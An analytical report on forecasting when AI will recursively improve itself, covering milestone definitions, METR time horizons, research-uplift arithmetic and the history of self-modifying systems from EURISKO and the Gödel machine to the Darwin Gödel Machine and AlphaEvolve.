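# Forecasting when AI will recursively improve itself, and whether decades of theory have become months of results

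## What recursive self-improvement is and which event to date

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems improve the systems and methods that produce their successors, so that each round of improvement helps with the next. "Full" RSI runs without human research work. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. By 2026, the companies that build the most capable models were reporting how much of their own research AI does, and forecasters were predicting when AI would do all of it.

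Anyone forecasting RSI has to ask when AI will take over AI research and whether the field has moved from theory to results unusually fast. The answer to the second question affects the first. If self-improvement ideas that stayed theoretical for decades became empirical results within months (the compression claim), the remaining steps may go quickly too. That expectation loses its support if the ideas matured at an ordinary pace and only the news of them came in a burst.

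In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a disagreement among people who study the same companies. Some take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on its way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Good's argument

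The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the classic argument in 1965 under the title *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
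4. Those machines would be better designers in turn, so the process would repeat. Good's name for the result was an "intelligence explosion", and he expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

There is little to dispute in the first three steps, but the fourth depends on an assumption about how hard each new improvement is to find. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. The times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never add up to more than two years, so any number of generations fits into that period. Now suppose each generation instead needs one and a half times as long as the last, because the easy improvements have already been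 made. The machines still get better, but the process slows down. We cannot tell from Good's reasoning alone which case holds.

Later writers have changed Good's argument. The loop requires only a system that excels at AI research, even if it is poor at law or medicine, whereas Good began with a machine that beats people at everything. Copying also matters, because a company with an AI as good as the top human researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, puts the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations in the "double digits".

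The idea of one machine rewriting itself has held up least well. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* contrasts it with a process spread over many specialised tools and many people. Researchers once had to derive by hand the gradients that determine how a neural network adjusts during training, and they had to do this for each new family of networks. Theano and later software automated that work, which let far more people work on neural networks, and some of them built better tools. On this account, the whole research system improves, including the people in it, and no single machine has to improve itself.

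### The research loop in an AI company

Developing a new model is a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as changing the order in which a model sees its training data, and an engineer turns it into code. The team runs an experiment by training one small model with the change and another without it. To evaluate the change, the team compares the two models on test problems and judges whether the gain is real and would hold at a larger scale. Changes that pass go into the training of the next large model. Once that model helps with ideas, code and experiments, the quality of one generation affects how soon the next arrives.

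Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people but remained well behind them in choosing goals.

In one Anthropic project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while a group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. The problem was an open one in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about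 $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Researchers call the missing skill research taste, the ability to choose, design and interpret experiments well. Anthropic tried to measure it by collecting 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour during a real session. Each model was given the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. These results are decent evidence that models can catch a researcher's lapses, but much weaker evidence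 that they choose better than researchers in general. They also depend on a Claude model's judgment.

People also review code and decide which results to trust. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic staff in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes passages from METR's report in which staff attributed the faster research mainly to AI assistance and much less to work that AI did autonomously.

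A sceptic could argue that choosing the problem is the part of research that matters, so a system without the judgement to do this remains an assistant however fast it codes. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This answer is good for the speed of ordinary progress but weaker for full recursive self-improvement, because as long as people set the direction, the time they take limits how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement.

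### Time horizon and the capabilities index

Forecasters track the models' progress mainly with two measures. METR's time horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR gives a model many tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50%. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later.

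The measure covers tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that this selects for tidy problems, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. A model that can handle day-long benchmark tasks may therefore still fail at a day of ordinary research, where the goal is vague and nobody has written a test for success.

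The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Because it links easy tests to hard ones, it can track progress for longer than a single benchmark, which stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

Index points have no natural unit, so anyone who claims that scores are rising "twice as fast" is assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point further down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, for example, that METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up changed considerably with the assumed spread of task difficulty.

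### Faster researchers and faster progress

Both yardsticks describe what a model can do, but forecasting RSI also requires estimating the model's effect on research. Two measures of that effect are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes an individual researcher or engineer. AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI's help in research, and it is nearly always smaller than labour uplift.

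Take a researcher who spends half her time coding and half on everything else. AI makes the coding 10 times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours for the rest plus 5 for the code, 55 in all, so the whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could not take her past 2. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

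1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The share of her time spent coding matters more than how much faster the coding gets. If coding took up 90% of her time, the same tenfold gain would make her work 5.3 times faster overall. The formula assumes that her mix of work stays the same, which may not be true. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments when an idea took a day or two to implement, and Brinsa notes that with AI they try far more of them. Some of those extra experiments will be valuable, though people had presumably been skipping the less promising ones.

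The amount of code produced measures progress even less directly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, but if the newer code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

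Speeding up researchers does not speed up progress in the company's models by the same factor either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much more productive researchers must be for capabilities to advance twice as fast.

Capabilities depend on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Researchers improve only the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration, so doubling the overall growth rate requires software efficiency to grow more than twice as fast. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3. If software normally supplies a share *w* of the growth, the factor is 1 + 1/*w*, which gives 3 for a share of one half and 2.5 for two thirds.

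Labour is also only one of the things that software research consumes, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first factor, she estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace, and she thinks about 10 may be necessary after some months. These figures assume that progress scales with the square root of labour. The necessary uplift is larger if experiments matter more than labour, and smaller if clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments.

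Data from Anthropic fit the general pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that the company's overall pace had about doubled. A reader who mistook the gain in individual productivity for the gain in overall pace would expect RSI far too soon.

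A further adjustment separates AI's contribution from the overall pace of progress. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, close to 2 raised to the power 0.8.

### Choosing an event that someone can judge

"RSI" is too loose a term for a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that RSI has no single moment of arrival, and that people who discuss "timelines" may mean a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, or the loss of any chance to change course. Forecasting therefore starts with picking an event and saying what would show that it has happened.

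In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described an "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, and announced that by its own measurements it had one. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, a model that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

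The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would rather give up. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a milestone between the two.

Anthropic's milestone is a rate of progress defined in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which ties the company's safety measures to the capabilities of its models. Cotra paraphrases the version in force since July 2026 as setting two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.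 SiliconANGLE quotes a shorter wording from the company, "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic held in August 2026 that it had not reached this point, but Cotra concluded in November that it had.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Who could verify it | From what data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | AI does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction | OpenAI, or an evaluator with access to its records | Task logs with human-time estimates, success rates and the number of human interventions |
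| Automated AI researcher | AI itself advances research on deep learning and alignment | OpenAI; outside scientists for any published results | The findings, attempts to replicate them, and records of who chose the questions |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's management, by judging a choice it never has to make | Trials in which some teams work without AI and others work without human coders |
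| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | The company, or an evaluator with very deep access | Research output of AI-only and human-only teams with equal computing power |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Experts in many fields who can use the model | Blind comparisons with leading practitioners, field by field |
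| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Progress runs at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic, or an evaluator with internal access | Scores and dates of unreleased models, growth of training compute, headcount, staff interviews |
| Successor built with no human involvement | AI designs, trains and tests the next model by itself | The company, or an auditor of the whole project | Records of every decision, code change and approval |

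TED-AI is the only milestone in the table that outsiders could judge mostly from a released model. To judge the others, they need extensive information from the company. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR received scores for internal models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, surveys and about 15 interviews, according to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot retrace how METR reached its verdict.

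Other evidence is easier to gather, but it is poor. When Anthropic based part of an earlier risk report on a staff survey, METR (2026) replied that the results gave little information about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. Suppose a company's index score rose by 10 points in a slow year and 15 in its best year, and now rises by 24. That is 2.4 times the slow year's gain and 1.6 times the best year's. A chart that began in the slow year would show progress more than doubling, but the company would not have crossed Anthropic's threshold, which refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. A forecast about this threshold also needs to specify the version of Anthropic's policy, because the definitions change. An earlier version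 had two AI research thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for causing dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling".

The preference tests behind AC and SAR have a different weakness, which is that no company will ever face the choice. A company could also prefer its automated researchers to the best human team and still get better results by keeping both, so SAR may arrive well before a successor built with no human involvement. Such a successor may never be built, even if the technology allows it. Anthropic expects that under full RSI people would move into oversight and verification, and a company that requires a human signature before each large training run would never meet a strict reading of "no human involvement". Becoming capable of building a successor without people is therefore a separate event from actually building one, and a safety rule could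 delay the second for years after the first.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still give very different dates. In an invented example, both expect doubled progress in 2026, AC in 2027, SAR in 2029 and a successor built without people in 2034. Asked when AI will start to improve itself recursively, the first says 2026 and the second 2034, because they define the term differently. A milder version of this disagreement appears in published work. AI Prospects holds that AI already improves itself recursively, through thousands of tools that ease research, while Anthropic writes of RSI that "we are not there yet". Both describe people using AI to speed up AI research, but AI Prospects dates RSI from the start of that feedback and Anthropic from the point when people are no longer involved.

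SAR best fits the question of when AI takes over AI research. Progress can double while people still direct everything, and TED-AI requires skill in fields irrelevant to building AI. But nobody can observe SAR directly, so forecasters use a measurable proxy, which requires a further judgement. For AC, the AI Futures Project uses an 80% time horizon of a certain length. According to the project, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, lowered the length he thought necessary from three years to one in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated at the time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by a little over six months.

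## How long self-improvement ideas took to become working systems

Decades of theory are said to have given way to results within months. The figure of months comes from popular commentary, and researchers who make similar claims are more careful about the interval. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that RSI went from an old theoretical idea to Silicon Valley's hot new technique "within a few years", and calls the change "so jarring as to defy belief". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write that theorists framed RSI decades before any system could plausibly attempt it, and that fragments of the loop are now engineering practice. The organisers of an April 2026 RSI workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, said that RSI "is moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems".

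The claim that decades of theory have become months of results supports an early date for full recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if little worked before, the recent results came quickly for reasons that will persist, and those results are what the theorists had in mind. Conitzer himself has doubts about the evidence, finding less direct support for RSI than for AI's danger to cybersecurity. He also recalls that a working group he joined in October 2026 soon had to ask what its members meant by the term.

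### Self-modifying programs before language models

Programs that changed their own rules were running by the early 1980s. EURISKO, by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, stored its heuristics (rules of thumb for finding promising ideas) in a form that let some of them rewrite others. Lenat published on this work in 1983. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Lenat's learner as self-modifying but "human-assisted".

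Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, wrote his diploma thesis on self-referential learning in 1987. Genetic programming breeds programs by varying them and keeping the best ones, and Schmidhuber's "meta" version also bred the programs that do the breeding. By the mid-1990s he and his colleagues had a working learner that could change its own rules for changing itself. A procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically checked the learner's past rewards and undid any self-modification that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber reports that such learners, solely by modifying themselves, solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings.

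Neural architecture search, the automatic design of neural networks, has a similar history. Researchers were using evolutionary methods to design small networks in the late 1980s. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for others and rewarded it when a design performed well. The resulting networks rivalled the best human designs on standard image and language tests. The search was not recursive, however, because a network's skill at recognising images does not help it design other networks.

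People had therefore turned these ideas into working programs long before the 2020s. But each program worked in a narrow domain that its makers had prepared for it, and none could have edited an ordinary piece of software. Few people were working on the problem, and Schmidhuber remarked that there had been little work on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories. When only a handful of people pursue an idea, a long delay is partly due to neglect, so it is a poor guide to how long a large, well-funded field would take to do the same work.

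### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

The Gödel machine is the best-known theoretical design for a program that improves itself. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal statement can refer to itself.

It begins with one program that deals with its task, in whatever way the designer knew, and another that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and what the designer knows about the environment. Its goal is to maximise expected utility, which Schmidhuber typically writes as the expected sum of all future rewards:

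u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ].

Here r(t) is the reward at time step t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. The proof searcher pairs candidate rewrites with proofs until it has a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

Then the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

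The right-hand side of this condition makes it hard to meet. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes and 110 if it adopts a candidate rewrite. Continuing to search may be worth 118, because a better rewrite is likely to turn up and adopting the first may rule it out. The Gödel machine would then keep searching, whereas a machine that accepted every improvement would adopt the first rewrite. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes the test is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the machine's limited resources and its initial method of searching for proofs. The proof also covers the later changes that a rewrite makes possible, so the machine needs no separate supervisor to check how it modifies itself.

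Schmidhuber acknowledged that some true statements have no proof, and that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. He thought this no great loss because people face the same restriction, but people often adopt improvements without proving anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent, a language model equipped with tools for working on software. More tools seem likely to help, but a tool that helps in one setting may hinder the agent in another, depending on how the model was trained. The researchers conclude that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial.

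### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own Python code in a loop:

1. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High scorers have better odds, and so do agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
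3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The archive lets the search recover from bad steps. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

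The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The new features included viewing a file by line numbers, making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose among them. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the software around it.

A comparison run supports the claim that the improvement was recursive. In that run, the original agent made all the modifications instead of the improved agents. Performance rose early and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. The new features also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

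The size of the gain is less certain. The best score among 80 agents on a limited set of tasks partly reflects luck and features that suit those particular tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, Zhang and colleagues' best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. The 50% on SWE-bench also comes from a subset of the benchmark, so it may be somewhat too high. A single run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep improving.

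"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" describes its system as an attempt to realise the dream of a Gödel machine. Like Schmidhuber's machine, the system edits the code it runs on and becomes better at editing. But Schmidhuber's machine was a theory because it had to prove that a change was worthwhile before making it, and his guarantee depends on that proof. The new system doesn't guarantee that a change is the best available, or even that it helps. Schmidhuber's optimality argument also requires that the machine be able to modify all of its software, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its language model or its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

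For these reasons, the 2025 system is more a replacement for the 2003 theory than an implementation of it. Its closer predecessor is the success-story algorithm, which had its first results in the 1990s and let a program modify itself, then kept the changes that worked. The new agents are more general, since they edit ordinary code and solve problems from real projects. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which rewrites itself on the basis of a proof, had still not been built 23 years after he proposed it.

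Before the Darwin Gödel Machine, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a language model this way in the Self-Taught Optimizer, published in 2023. They wrote a short "improver" program that asks a language model for better versions of a given piece of code and returns the best one. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. With GPT-4, the later versions did better on other tasks, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, since the language model didn't change.

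### AlphaEvolve and Google's own training runs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Unlike the systems above, it made training a new model cheaper. It keeps a population of programs, and Google's Gemini language models modify the better ones. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator and so decides what counts as a better program.

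One program that AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel, a small routine that runs constantly during training and multiplies large matrices by splitting them into smaller blocks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new version runs 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so by Amdahl's law, a 1% overall saving means the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of the training time.

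Here Gemini models found a way to train Gemini models faster, which is a form of recursive self-improvement, but a very weak one. If every round saved another 1%, training time would halve only after 69 rounds, and each new saving would have to be as large as the last even though engineers and AI had already found the easiest ones.

Google DeepMind's other figures are harder to convert into faster AI progress. AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another routine common in language models, by up to 32.5%, but the company does not say how much training time this saves. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling work in data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips. The labour saved may matter more than any of these gains, because optimising a kernel took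 days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. All these figures come from the developer.

### The systems of 2026

Several successors let AI change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents (2026), a system that can also modify its procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides which agents to develop further by considering a whole family of descendants, not just one agent's score.

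Other systems work on training language models. *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists of one written prompt and 630 lines of training code. *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You* reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days on one graphics processor and found 20 changes that improved training. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, simply asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for a better model, it tested a series of improvements with some success. The result was far weaker than the AI that made it, as expected with so little computing power. Carrying out the steps of training is therefore no longer the obstacle, at least on a small scale.

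A start-up called Recursive has automated more of the research loop. In June 2026 it published results from a system that runs many lines of experiment, records what worked and combines the successful changes. One test was a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?* reports that people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds over two years, and that the system cut it by almost 3% more, to 77.5 seconds. When the system started from a much weaker program that took 15 minutes, it cut the time to about 185 seconds, still more than twice the human record.

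In October Recursive released a model, Flint. The company says that its research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to Flint's architecture and training methods. Recursive next aims to use Flint to improve the Eureka Machine, which it has not yet done. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for the German magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) wrote that, as of July 2026, no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself.

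### Measuring the lag

How long an idea took to become a working system depends on when we say it began and which result we count as that system. For most of the ideas in this history, both choices are debatable.

| Idea | Set out | First working result | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that designs a better successor (Good) | 1965 | None; Recursive's Flint (2026) is a partial step | 61 so far |
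| Heuristics that rewrite heuristics | 1983 | EURISKO itself, with human help | About 0 |
| Programs that breed programs (Nichael Cramer) | 1985 | Very small programs in 1985; AlphaEvolve in 2025 | 0 or 40 |
| Learning that changes its own way of learning (Schmidhuber's thesis) | 1987 | Success-story learners in 1994–97; Hyperagents in 2026 | 7 to 10, or 39 |
| Automatic design of neural networks | Late 1980s | Small networks almost at once; designs that rivalled human ones in 2016 | About 0, or nearly 30 |
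| A program that rewrites itself after a proof (the Gödel machine) | 2003 | None with proofs; the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 without them | 23 so far, or 22 |
| A language model that improves the program calling it | 2023 | The Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023 | About 0 |

Whether theory appears to have waited decades for results depends on which starting point and which result are chosen, with later results making the wait look longer. AlphaEvolve came 40 years after Cramer's work on genetic programming, but only two years after Google DeepMind used language models to discover new algorithms in 2023.

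Even if everyone agreed on the dates, a plain average would understate how long ideas take to become working systems. It leaves out ideas that nobody has built yet, and the ideas that take longest are the most likely to be missing. Statisticians call the lags for these ideas right-censored, which means we know only that each lag is at least as long as the idea's current age.

In a hypothetical set of five ideas, researchers realised three after 22, 30 and 38 years, and the other two remain unrealised after 23 and 61 years. Averaging only the realised ideas gives 30 years. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, uses all five. For each age at which an idea was realised, it calculates what share of the ideas that reached that age unrealised remained so afterwards, and it multiplies these shares together.

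| Years since the idea | Ideas still open just before | Realised | Estimated share still unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

Only three ideas remain in the count at 30 years, because the one that has waited 23 years so far drops out at 23. That idea still affects the estimate, since it was one of the five that could have succeeded at 22 years. The estimated share of ideas still waiting first falls below one half at 38 years, so the median lag is 38 years, not 30.

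With so few cases, the estimate is fragile. If the data included two more ideas that had gone 40 years without a result, the estimated share still unrealised after 38 years would be 0.51. The curve would then never fall to one half, so the data would give no median, though the average for the realised ideas would still be 30 years. The method also assumes that unrealised ideas have the same prospects as ideas of the same age that remain under observation. If some are impossible, as a practical proof-based machine may be, they will never be realised. A list of remembered ideas also contains too many successes, because people remember Good's paper and the Gödel machine partly for what came later.

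The average lag for recent ideas is also misleading, because it leaves out those that have not yet become working systems. If every idea took between 1 and 40 years, with each whole number of years equally likely in every period, a list of realised ideas compiled in 2026 would include all those from 1986, with an average lag of 20.5 years. It would include ideas from 2021 only if they took five years or less, so their average lag would be 3 years. The lag would appear to have shrunk nearly sevenfold, although nothing had sped up. This objection applies to the Self-Taught Optimizer's short lag and to any other list of quick successes from the 2020s. A fair comparison would use the share of ideas from each period that became working systems within, say, three years. Nobody appears to have collected that data.

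### Why the results came together

Even with these corrections, results still cluster between 2023 and 2026, mostly because of large language models. Every self-improvement method needs a source of changes worth testing. Older systems varied their programs more or less blindly, so almost every change to a large program would have broken it. A language model trained on human code proposes changes that often work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive until the advent of powerful LLM agents". This claim is too strong for the version that requires proofs, but it fits the systems that rely on tests. The Self-Taught Optimizer provides more direct evidence, since the same method succeeded with GPT-4 and failed with GPT-3.5.

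If one new technology made the Self-Taught Optimizer, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents possible, they are closer to a single event than to four separate advances, and they give less reason to expect the next old problem to be solved soon. Better language models may or may not supply what the remaining problems need. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and talked to Schlak shortly before joining OpenAI, thinks the real gap is verification, because an AI that cannot tell whether its own result is good may stop improving itself after one round.

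Looser definitions also enlarge the cluster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a strict definition from the 2000s, under which RSI must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the changes and use the revised version afterwards. An agent that saves useful notes to its own memory could qualify under this definition, though few people in 1965 or 2003 would have called that an intelligence explosion.

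Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. Work on open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, was rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a separate review that concluded that evidence for persistent and compounding improvement remains limited.

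In Chen and colleagues' main sample, the number of papers grew from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement accepted 110 papers. These counts measure how many people work on the subject and what they call it. They would rise even if each idea took as long as before to become a working system. Chen and colleagues also warn that their search favours recent and busy topics.

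Naming new systems after old theories makes the history look neater than it was. Zhang and colleagues named the Darwin Gödel Machine after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber was listed among the organisers of the ICLR workshop. There is nothing improper in this, since the newer researchers did take ideas from the older ones. But people who match a result to a theory after the fact can choose the theory that fits best and overlook the parts that don't. Checking a system against the conditions its theory set in advance guards against this. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not meet the conditions set for the Gödel machine.

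The best evidence on whether the delay between idea and working system has really shortened comes from problems that researchers named as open and then solved, at least in part. In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues left two extensions for future work: letting the system change its own search process, and letting it retrain its language model. By 2026 Hyperagents had made the modification procedure editable, a substantial step towards the first. Recursive's work on Flint is a step towards the second, though the company says the new model has not yet improved the system that helped to build it. So substantial progress on one closely related problem took about a year, and partial progress on a harder one took 17 months. That is quick by the standards of the 1990s, but two problems are a very small sample, and the researchers already had some idea how to attack both.

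The claim that decades of theory have become months of results is therefore about half right. Once language models could write competent code, working self-modifying agents followed within a year or two, and better models kept making the same methods more useful. But decades of theory did not turn into results, since the strictest theory is still unrealised and the approach that succeeded had been working on a small scale since the 1990s. The recent pace is better evidence of how fast researchers exploit a new tool than of how long it will take to automate the parts of research that the tool does badly. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a co-founder of Recursive, told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement, yet he put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

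### From demonstration to routine use

A demonstration affects the pace of AI development only when a company uses the method in its everyday work, and this second lag can be much shorter or longer than the first. For AlphaEvolve it was short. A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) said the system had gone from pilot testing to a core component of the company's infrastructure. Chip designers used it regularly, and in two days it had found better rules for managing cached data, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside users waited longer. At the announcement, the company was planning early access only for selected academics, and a year later it was bringing the system to businesses.

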